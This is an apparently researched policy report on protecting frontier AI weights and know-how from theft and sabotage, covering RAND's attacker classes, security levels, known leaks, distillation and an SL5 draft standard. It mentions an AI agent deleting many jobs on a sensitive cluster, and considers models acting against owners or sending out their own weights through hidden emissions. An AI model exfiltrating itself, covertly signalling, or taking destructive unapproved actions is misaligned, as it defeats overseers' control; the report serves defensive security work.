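# Protecting AI development from theft and sabotage, and what an international security agency could do

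## What has to be protected, and why other states are affected

The security of AI development means protecting advanced AI models, and the data centres, chips and know-how behind them, from theft and sabotage. Sabotage is deliberate damage, open or hidden, to a model, a training run, a chip or a data centre. Only a few companies and state bodies, usually called frontier developers, train models at or near the best level of the day, and each largely sets its own security standards. But a stolen copy of a model runs just as well in another country, and an attack on a data centre in one country can alarm governments in others. Several authors have therefore proposed an international security agency for AI, though nobody has founded one.

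### From chips to a working model

Developers train and run large AI models on processors called AI chips, or accelerators. The developer, or a cloud company on its behalf, links thousands of these chips in a data centre. Thieves can divert chips or copy their designs. A saboteur can swap a component, change the firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip), or cut the power or cooling. Sella Nevo, director of a research centre at the think tank RAND, said that the firmware of these chips is usually not audited (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He also thought machine learning software was less secure than most other software because the industry is rushing to market.

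Training data and algorithmic insights, which make models better or cheaper to train, also need protection. An intruder can copy the data, which reduces the owner's advantage somewhat, or add examples that teach the model a hidden flaw, which may do much more harm. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the strongest grade of protection, says algorithmic insights are even harder to guard than the model itself, because an insight can be a couple of lines of code. A thief can use a stolen insight to speed up their own research and to see where sabotage would do damage.

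During training, chips process the data and gradually adjust an enormous set of numbers called the model weights. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers save copies at intervals in case of faults, so there is something worth stealing long before training ends. Nevo put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Both models are old now, and training costs were already rising when he spoke. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs some chips, some skill and perhaps details of the model's design. Nevo considered these needs minor compared with training a model from scratch.

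Once the model is in use, the developer loads the weights onto many machines so that customers can send questions through an interface, and each machine has to be guarded. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes also on researchers' own laptops. Customers see the model's answers but not its weights, and a rival can collect those answers in bulk to train its own model. This is called distillation, and developers consider it an attack when someone does it at scale against their terms. Another threat is insiders, people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage. Thiergart would include the AI systems themselves, because a capable system working inside a data centre might act against its owner.

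### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort such harms by the property an attacker breaks. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, and a thief who copies model weights breaks it. Integrity means that nobody changes data or systems without authorisation, and an attacker who plants false examples in the training data breaks it, even if he takes nothing. Availability means that authorised users can use a system when they need it, and an attack on the cooling plant that halts a training run breaks it.

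The three can conflict. Spare copies of the weights protect a developer against a fire or a wrecked run, but each one is also another copy to steal. RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, grades only protection against theft, because Nevo's team limited its study to the confidentiality of weights. An agency that adopted the scale unchanged would still need rules against sabotage.

### Why one developer's security concerns other states

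A stolen model runs without its developer's safeguards. Developers of closed models monitor how customers use them, block dangerous requests and shut accounts, but they can do this only while the model runs on machines they control. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little after a theft, because whoever holds the weights can reverse that training. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which as few as ten examples, at a cost of under 20 US cents, undid a model's safety training. The developer may be in one country, the thief in a second, and the hospital or power grid he attacks in a third, where defenders may not know that the model was stolen.

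Theft also undermines agreements. If two states promise to run their most capable models only under inspection, inspectors can visit the declared data centres, but a stolen copy would run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every running copy. They find it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and then monitor that data centre closely. Such monitoring proves little if the weights can be stolen, so they list protecting weights among the work that has to start early. A government that wanted to cheat could also give a copy to a friendly company and report it stolen.

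Security also affects the pace of development. A developer six months ahead of its rivals could use three of those months for testing and still be ahead. If a rival can steal the weights and the insights behind them, it can erase that lead, and pausing to test seems only to help the thief. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that with strong export controls on chips and very strong security around weights, the United States could regulate its developers at home without fear of frontier development elsewhere, at least for a while. Security permits a slower pace but doesn't guarantee one, since a developer with a safe lead may use it to go faster. This argument will also divide states in a way that the others do not, because a government that is behind gains nothing obvious from protecting the leader's advantage. If the leader does slow down, however, that government faces a smaller risk of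 an accident that crosses its own borders.

Suspicion of sabotage can start a conflict even if no sabotage took place. Thiergart describes covert damage that is very hard to detect and appears at first only as gradual underperformance. Training runs also go wrong without interference, so a government whose leading project falters for weeks may be unable to tell a bug from an attack, and may retaliate against a rival that did nothing. Some strategists propose threatening sabotage as a deterrent, which would make such suspicions more reasonable. This is a plausible forecast based on incentives; Thiergart cites no case of two states fighting, or coming close to it, over a spoiled training run.

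### The open-weight objection

All this effort may achieve very little, because the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, trail the best closed models by months. Spending heavily to keep a model secret may be hard to justify if a comparable one will soon be free.

The measurements make the objection a serious one. *Open-weight models*, a running list of results from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the average lag of open-weight models at four months across abilities in general as of May 2026, up from about three in October 2025. On Epoch AI's index, four months is 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed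 model had reached 93 days earlier.

The lag looks somewhat longer for cyberattacks, the field where the danger is easiest to test. Epoch AI's latest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower number comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models four months older. The higher number comes from attacks on simulated networks. In one simulation, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers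 the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they include no active defenders.

Most countries cannot train a frontier model. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips and China about 15 per cent, so open weights are the main route to AI capacity for nearly everyone else. He argues that restricting them would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. Governments outside the two leading countries may well ask why they should help guard those countries' secrets. Part of the answer is that an agency could prevent theft while leaving each developer free to publish.

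The lag may matter most where the capability is most dangerous. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattack tools by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived with strong abilities of the same kind, about five months after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues write for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution worked. Still, a thief who copied Mythos Preview in April would have had its abilities immediately, leaving the defenders without those five months to prepare.

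Independent tests also suggest that the gap at the top is larger than the average lag indicates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels of exploit-building. AISI also warns that its own figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in spring 2026.

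Nevo told Rodriguez that a stolen model loses some of its value in economic competition once newer models overtake it, but a model that can do something terrible can still do it after its developer has moved on. That is true when the newer models are closed, but once an equally able model is free to download, an attacker no longer needs to steal one. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had reported that the downloadable model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Securing closed models will not keep attackers from using that ability.

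Public measurements may also understate the distance because they compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, and nobody outside the companies can say how much earlier. Developers of open-weight models also have to keep weights secret before release, as closed developers do. Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

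The lag also depends partly on security. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could slip to about nine months behind as the United States tightens access to rented chips and developers block distillation. The estimate is a guess in the trade press, and several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. If it is even partly right, weak security is part of the reason the lag is short enough to make secrecy look pointless.

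Thiergart answers the objection by pointing to sabotage. Publishing a model's weights removes the motive to steal them, but not the motive to sabotage the next training run. She expects that motive to grow as rivals draw level, especially once AI systems do much of the research on their successors and progress speeds up. A project that lost weeks at that point might never catch up. Open-weight developers also depend on data centres that could be sabotaged. An attacker who tampered with an open model before its release would pass the flaw on to everyone who downloaded it.

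Security is still justified despite this objection, but the objection should affect what is kept secret and for how long. Strong secrecy is worthwhile only for the newest and most dangerous models, and only until something equivalent is public. Protection against sabotage should continue even after that.

### Who has the duty now

No international agency is responsible for preventing the theft or sabotage of AI models. Security is left to the companies and to national law. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. The report finds that most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. AISI and CAISI test models,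 but each belongs to a single government. Gomes wants a multilateral body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Until one exists, a government worried about a developer in another country can question the company or the company's government, but it cannot send an inspector.

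## Judging the attackers and choosing a level of protection

Anyone protecting an AI model must first decide whom to protect it from. Defences that stop a lone hacker will not stop an intelligence service, but defending against an intelligence service is more expensive and slows research. A widely used framework in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and matches each with a level of security.

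An official using the framework would first estimate who would want the model and how much effort they would put into getting it. The official would then find the class of attacker that fits this effort, look up the matching security level, and check the developer's defences against every route open to that class. RAND supplies the scales, but the user must make the first estimate. The framework does not establish how dangerous a given model is or what protection a government ought to demand.

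### Five classes of attacker

The classes run from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). They describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several classes, depending on how much it commits to each operation.

| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills | Days | Up to $1,000 | No tools in place, no access | Hobbyist hacker |
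| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major tools but no access; an insider has access but few resources | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | Standard operation by a leading intelligence agency |
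| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | Top priority of one of the most capable states |

Each class includes everything the classes below it can do. The people, months and dollars are for comparison, so an operation belongs in OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for months, whoever carries it out. One person using AI may therefore belong in a higher class than the headcount suggests, because attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted the 2024 definitions without changing the numbers.

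An operation can do more than its budget suggests. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each, but it doesn't have to spend that on building tools, because the state paid for them long ago and uses them in many operations. RAND therefore warns against estimating how safe a system is by what it would cost to break into it from scratch.

The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer can assume that such a state would run an OC4 operation against almost any valuable model. The state would reserve its OC5 operations for the few things it wants most, and the developer has little way of knowing whether its model is one of them. Intelligence services may know, which is one reason governments have to take part in choosing the level of protection.

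OC3 is unusual in grouping crime syndicates with a company's own staff. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures overlap only partly, so a company could keep out every outside criminal and still lose its weights to a senior researcher.

### Thirty-eight routes and how experts rated them

RAND lists 38 ways someone could reach and copy model weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, including distillation. The rest are nontrivial access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting or pressuring people). Seven of the 38 are physical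 and five are human, so nearly a third fall outside a software security team's usual work.

The team listed a route if it found evidence that someone had used the route successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for real cases that were not public. It then gave each route a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. The score represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps are still needed.

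These scores depend heavily on expert opinion. The team interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists, eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and two experts on insiders. It showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and brought some of them together in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes and focused on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores, so the published score is what the report calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. The team overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted the expert's view.

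The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer security and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, and about everything that OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. On the AI-specific routes, they mostly agreed that nobody knew enough to judge. An official can therefore rely on scores in the lower half of the scale much as on ordinary professional advice, but should treat those in the upper half as informed guesses by people who have seen some of the evidence and cannot publish it.

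A score for one operation also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a defender who notices the first will be harder to surprise and an attacker who stays unnoticed can learn from each failure.

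### The five security levels

Security level SL1 protects against OC1, SL2 against OC2, and so on. RAND illustrates each level with a benchmark, a list of measures that its experts consider roughly the minimum for that level. Measures against a route first appear in the benchmark for the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that route. On eight of the 38 routes, OC1 to OC3 all score 1 but OC4 or OC5 scores higher. A company that has only worried about criminals may not have thought of these routes.

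An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, and modern commercial software and cloud services provide much of what it needs. SL2 adds industry's best current practices, applied without gaps, and should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. SL3 extends protection to insiders and organised crime. From SL4 onwards, the opponent is a state, and defenders no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware where security depends on them.

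SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An agency that wrote SL5 into a treaty would therefore be requiring a level of protection that some specialists consider excessive and others useless.

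A system's security level depends on its weakest route of attack. Spending more on software defences does not make up for an unguarded spare copy of the weights or an employee who can be bribed. An inspector who found equipment at SL4 but staff handling at SL2 would therefore have to report SL2, not an average of the two.

### A coding assistant and an automated researcher

For example, the owner of a model that helps programmers with ordinary work would lose money if a rival copied it, and a criminal might run it without paying. A state might want it too, but models nearly as good become free to download within months, so few states would make stealing it a top priority. The likely attackers are crime syndicates, industrial spies and staff. They all belong in OC3, which suggests that the model needs SL3.

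If a model could do most of the work of AI research, from proposing experiments to running them and building on the results, a thief with enough chips could run many copies of it to develop better models. The theft could save a rival state years, and a state that feared falling behind permanently might well make it one of its few top priorities. The likely attacker is therefore OC5, and the matching level is SL5.

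If a model needs SL5 and SL5 does not yet exist, a government could forbid training the model until the protection is ready, or allow training at SL4 and accept that a determined state may get the model. The government has to choose before training starts, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as the developer saves them. RAND advises developers who expect to need a high level soon to start on the measures that take years while they are still completing the lower levels.

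At that point nobody can be sure which of the two models it will be. A coding assistant improves gradually, and the tests meant to show when it has become a researcher may stop being informative before it does. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now score too high on its best task-based tests for the results to distinguish between them. When tests can't settle which model a developer will have, the cautious choice is the level of protection meant for the more dangerous one. That level is expensive, and a developer that doubts its model will become that capable has a strong reason to resist paying for it.

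Developers already tie security to capability in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests frontier models, found security measures for model weights in eleven policies and capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as help with weapons, and the developer promises stronger safeguards for models that reach it. Each company writes its own thresholds, so two developers could choose different levels of security for models with the same abilities.

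### What is known to have leaked

The clearest criminal case involves the theft of know-how. According to US prosecutors, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Meanwhile, he was setting up a company in China. Google became suspicious in December 2023, when it detected him uploading more files while he was in China. It found the earlier copying after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

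Ding was the least-resourced kind of OC3 attacker, working alone with a staff pass. His company had one of the best security departments in the industry, yet it took about a year and a half to discover the theft after he first copied files. If he had not tried again, or if nobody had recognised him in Beijing, the theft might never have been discovered.

AI companies can also lose secrets through their staff's messages. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The hacker is not known to have reached the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the intrusion from the New York Times more than a year later.

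Weights have leaked at least once. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. RAND treats this as a definite case of a leading model leaking irretrievably, and a leak from the French company Mistral as an arguable one. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, because the leakers, or someone close to them, had received the weights legitimately, so the developer's own defences made little difference. A few months after the LLaMA leak, Meta itself published the weights of the model's successor, which suggests that the company did not regard the loss as a disaster.

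Suppliers are another weak point. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill* describes how hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The theft was part of a wave of attacks on software that AI developers share, and Google's threat analysts traced one of the largest to hackers linked to North Korea.

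In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the access and found that nobody had reached the weights. The contractors could still query the model, which for some purposes is nearly as useful as having the weights. But they lost access once the key stopped working, whereas someone who had stolen the weights could have kept using the model.

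### Distillation on a large scale

Distillation is by far the most visible form of loss, because the owner can see the questions sent to its model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (cybersecurity) and the FBI (federal policing), publicly named distillation campaigns.

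The number of exchanges does not show how much a rival gained. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts an attack as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves the copier's model at tasks such as coding, cyberattack or biology. The February figure is about 1,600 times that volume, but that total was spread across three companies, and the second condition is hard to check from outside. Anthropic measured it indirectly by training base models on its own transcripts. Rewriting the model's visible reasoning before showing it to customers clearly reduced what the copy learned about coding and cyberattack, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust".

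Distillation fits the security scale badly. Attackers in the lower classes can attempt it, since it takes only enough accounts and a modest budget. Yet a developer with SL5 protection around its weights would still be exposed to it as long as it sold answers to the public. The attacker still has to train their own model, which is usually worse than the original. An agency should count distillation separately, because a rise in campaigns is little evidence of whether the weights are safe.

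### How much the missing thefts prove

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights. None of the cases that became public in 2026 was a confirmed theft of weights either. Contractors used a key to reach Anthropic's model, and the Mercor thieves took data. The December 2026 warnings about weak security at two developers were about what a state could do, and included no claim that one had done it.

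The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft took place. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and a state that had stolen a model would gain by using it secretly. RAND notes that skilled intruders usually stay undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies that find an intruder may also keep it from the public, as OpenAI did in 2023.

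Suppose that a successful theft had an 80 per cent chance of staying out of public view. Someone who initially put the chance that a theft had occurred at 50 per cent should then lower it only to 44 per cent on hearing of no confirmed case. The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, but the experts' remarks about state operations suggest a figure at least as high.

Developers' records also have gaps. At Anthropic, an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company had no monitoring record of the agent's work, so it noticed only because of the damage, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. It believes the agent made a mistake but cannot confirm this. A thief who only copied files would not have caused damage that could alert the company.

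None of this shows that a theft has happened. The known losses came through an employee, an early recipient, a lone hacker and a careless supplier, all routes near the bottom of the scale. States may not have needed more advanced methods, or OC4 and OC5 operations may have taken place that nobody has made public. Both explanations support closing the easier routes first, and neither gives a government grounds for stopping at SL3.

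### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at SL3, far short of what it takes to resist a state like China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

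*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is partly valid, because an outside reviewer cannot test whether the company's monitoring would catch an employee copying weights, or count the people who can reach them. But a reviewer without access may also miss weaknesses, so the true level of security could as easily be lower than the rating as higher.

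According to the summary of the appendix on weight security in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's protections cover cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand these attackers. Nobody is claiming SL4, so the dispute is only about whether the two companies have fully reached SL3.

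Whether Anthropic meets SL3 may depend on what it means by "insiders". RAND places insiders in OC3 and gives a senior member of the research team as an example. If the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic leaves out include such a person, the company falls short of SL3 by its own description. If the term covers only agents whom a foreign service has planted or recruited, the company could still qualify. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* raises a similar problem with the company's earlier standard, which excluded both state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with state-level resources. It argues that the exception for insiders does not extend to employees of the cloud companies that host the models, so Anthropic has to defend against them as well. An agreement between states would need to define "insider"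 before anyone could measure compliance.

Outsiders have little to check such claims against. The August report lists ten controls, but the blogger points out that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without indicating which six. The company has good reason to hide its weak points from attackers, but an inspector would have to see those caveats to confirm any level of protection.

Anthropic also expects the problem to grow, because it is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security is uneven and because models are improving faster than defences. It also argues that as developers verify customers more strictly and block distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A standard that required both measures but left the weights at SL3 could push a determined rival towards theft.

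Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which slow down work on the models. A company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and should be required to. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they are already recruiting from US intelligence. These recruits know how states attack, which companies need to learn before they attempt SL4, but SL4 also requires isolated buildings and special hardware.

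The warnings came two days after the NSA said undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. US officials added in a joint statement that the danger was not immediate and widespread. If the discoveries are as serious as the NSA suggests, spies might want them more than the models that made them, and a description of one might fit in an email.

### Know-how is harder to guard than weights

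Choosing a level of protection for the weights leaves open how to protect the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, using a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. They kept the attacker classes and the nine categories, and identified 44 routes of attack. Six are new, and most of those involve watching, listening to or questioning people with relevant knowledge. The security levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the measures for weights.

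An insight is harder to protect than the weights of a frontier model, which fill terabytes. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and limit how much data leaves. An insight is in documents, on laptops, in chat messages and in the heads of the people who developed it, some of whom will later work for a competitor. It can leak in a remark over dinner, and an alarm for large data transfers will not detect it. Workshop participants rated human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat. They thought even an amateur could use several of the routes, because success there depends more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

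Stolen weights are useful at once but lose value as newer models appear, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. A thief without chips, data and engineers can do little with a training method except sell it. The states best able to use a stolen method are therefore those closest behind the leader, while stolen weights would also be useful to a group that could never have trained a model.

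The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know the whole. At ISL2, a team shares sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption and restricts foreign travel. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and staff may have to live on site. These rules hamper research, which depends on people combining ideas from different fields. Experts from intelligence mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, whereas some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

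A developer can protect its model weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. This choice would be hard to justify for a model that automates research, because the model could produce the insights itself, and anyone who read its output would have them without accessing the weights.

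## Keeping model weights from being copied out

A developer can delete spare copies of the weights and withdraw access rights with little effort, but withstanding a state's top-priority operation to steal them takes new buildings, new chips and different working habits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for doing so. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data centre operators. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and mainly addresses the case of a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves.

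### Fewer copies and fewer people

To protect a model's weights, the developer first has to find every copy, and researchers' laptops are an obvious place to start. RAND's list of attack routes includes finding a less secure copy elsewhere. There may be many copies, including versions saved during training, backups, and copies on test machines and at each cloud company that runs the model. The developer then has to delete what it can and move the rest into guarded storage.

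Most employees who use a model don't need the file that holds its weights, so they can query it through an interface, much as customers do. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes hardening every such interface (including those for staff), limiting how much data can pass through it, and keeping the most flexible kinds of access on isolated networks. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues warn in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that a single insider could take years of research out of a company in minutes. If fewer people can reach the weights, a foreign service has fewer people to bribe, threaten or impersonate, and the company can investigate each of them properly.

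Software also needs to be cut down. The code at a leading AI company can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo, and a flaw in any program that can reach the weights may let an attacker in. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that SL5 would require radically simpler systems. She listed designing a simpler training system among the unsolved research problems.

### A network cut off from the outside

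The draft then puts all work on the protected models onto an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. This stops attackers who work only remotely, because they would have to get a person, a device or a tampered component inside. Other attackers can still get through, and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 routes of attack.

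The isolated network may cover several sites. Thiergart had said that hardly any leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert, and the draft lets them work from an office in San Francisco if it meets the same standard as the data centre. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it.

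The rooms follow the US rules for places where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors so that no one can slip in behind them. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

All computers emit faint radio signals, and shielding keeps outside eavesdroppers from using them to reconstruct data. The racks that hold the weights have a second shield, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also want this shield because an advanced model might be able to send messages out by varying its machine's emissions.

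For a government room of this kind, an official outside the company checks that the building complies. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager makes this check. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

### The weight enclave and its outbound limit

The draft places one or more weight enclaves inside the isolated network. Only machines in an enclave can read the weights, so training, fine-tuning, answering questions and research on the model's internal workings all take place there. Other experiments, including those the model designs, run in the wider isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network directly connects enclaves to each other.

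Researchers outside the enclave need results from it, so some data has to leave. The draft would limit this flow with hardware that cannot send more than a fixed amount of data per second. The limit works even if an intruder has defeated every other defence unnoticed, and it applies whether the thief is a spy, an employee or the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the rate, because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker.

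Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and outbound traffic is capped at 1 megabit a second. Two terabytes is 16 million megabits, so copying out all the weights would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. If a token of text takes 4 bytes, the same cap allows about 31,000 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion a day, far more than a research staff could read.

A company that serves the public needs much more bandwidth. Sending out 10 million tokens a second takes 40 megabytes a second, and a thief using all of that could copy out the weights in about 14 hours. A careful thief would use only part of it to avoid crowding out legitimate traffic, so the last column is based on a tenth of the bandwidth.

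| Outbound cap | Text per second | Full copy at the cap | Full copy at a tenth of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 31,000 tokens | 185 days | 5 years |
| 10 megabits a second | 310,000 tokens | 19 days | 185 days |
| 320 megabits (40 megabytes) a second | 10 million tokens | 14 hours | 6 days |

At 4 bytes a token, the weights are as large as 500 billion tokens of text. Whatever the cap on outbound data, a thief using all of it would need as long to copy out the weights as the developer would need to send out 500 billion tokens. The cap therefore suits internal research, where the useful output is small compared with the model, but not serving a model to large numbers of users. The draft also assumes that output is small compared with the model, and calls for other controls where it is not.

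An attacker could steal the weights sooner by compressing them or by taking parts from several copies. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time needed at the lowest cap from 185 days to 46. If the developer kept the same model in ten enclaves, each with its own cap, an attacker inside all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in less than 19 days. Extra copies are therefore a risk even when all of them are in enclaves.

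A developer can also keep the cap low by sending out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave the enclave, or sending out only a general plan for an experiment and having weaker models outside carry it out. But the plan may contain a valuable research idea, and no workable cap would keep that idea from getting out.

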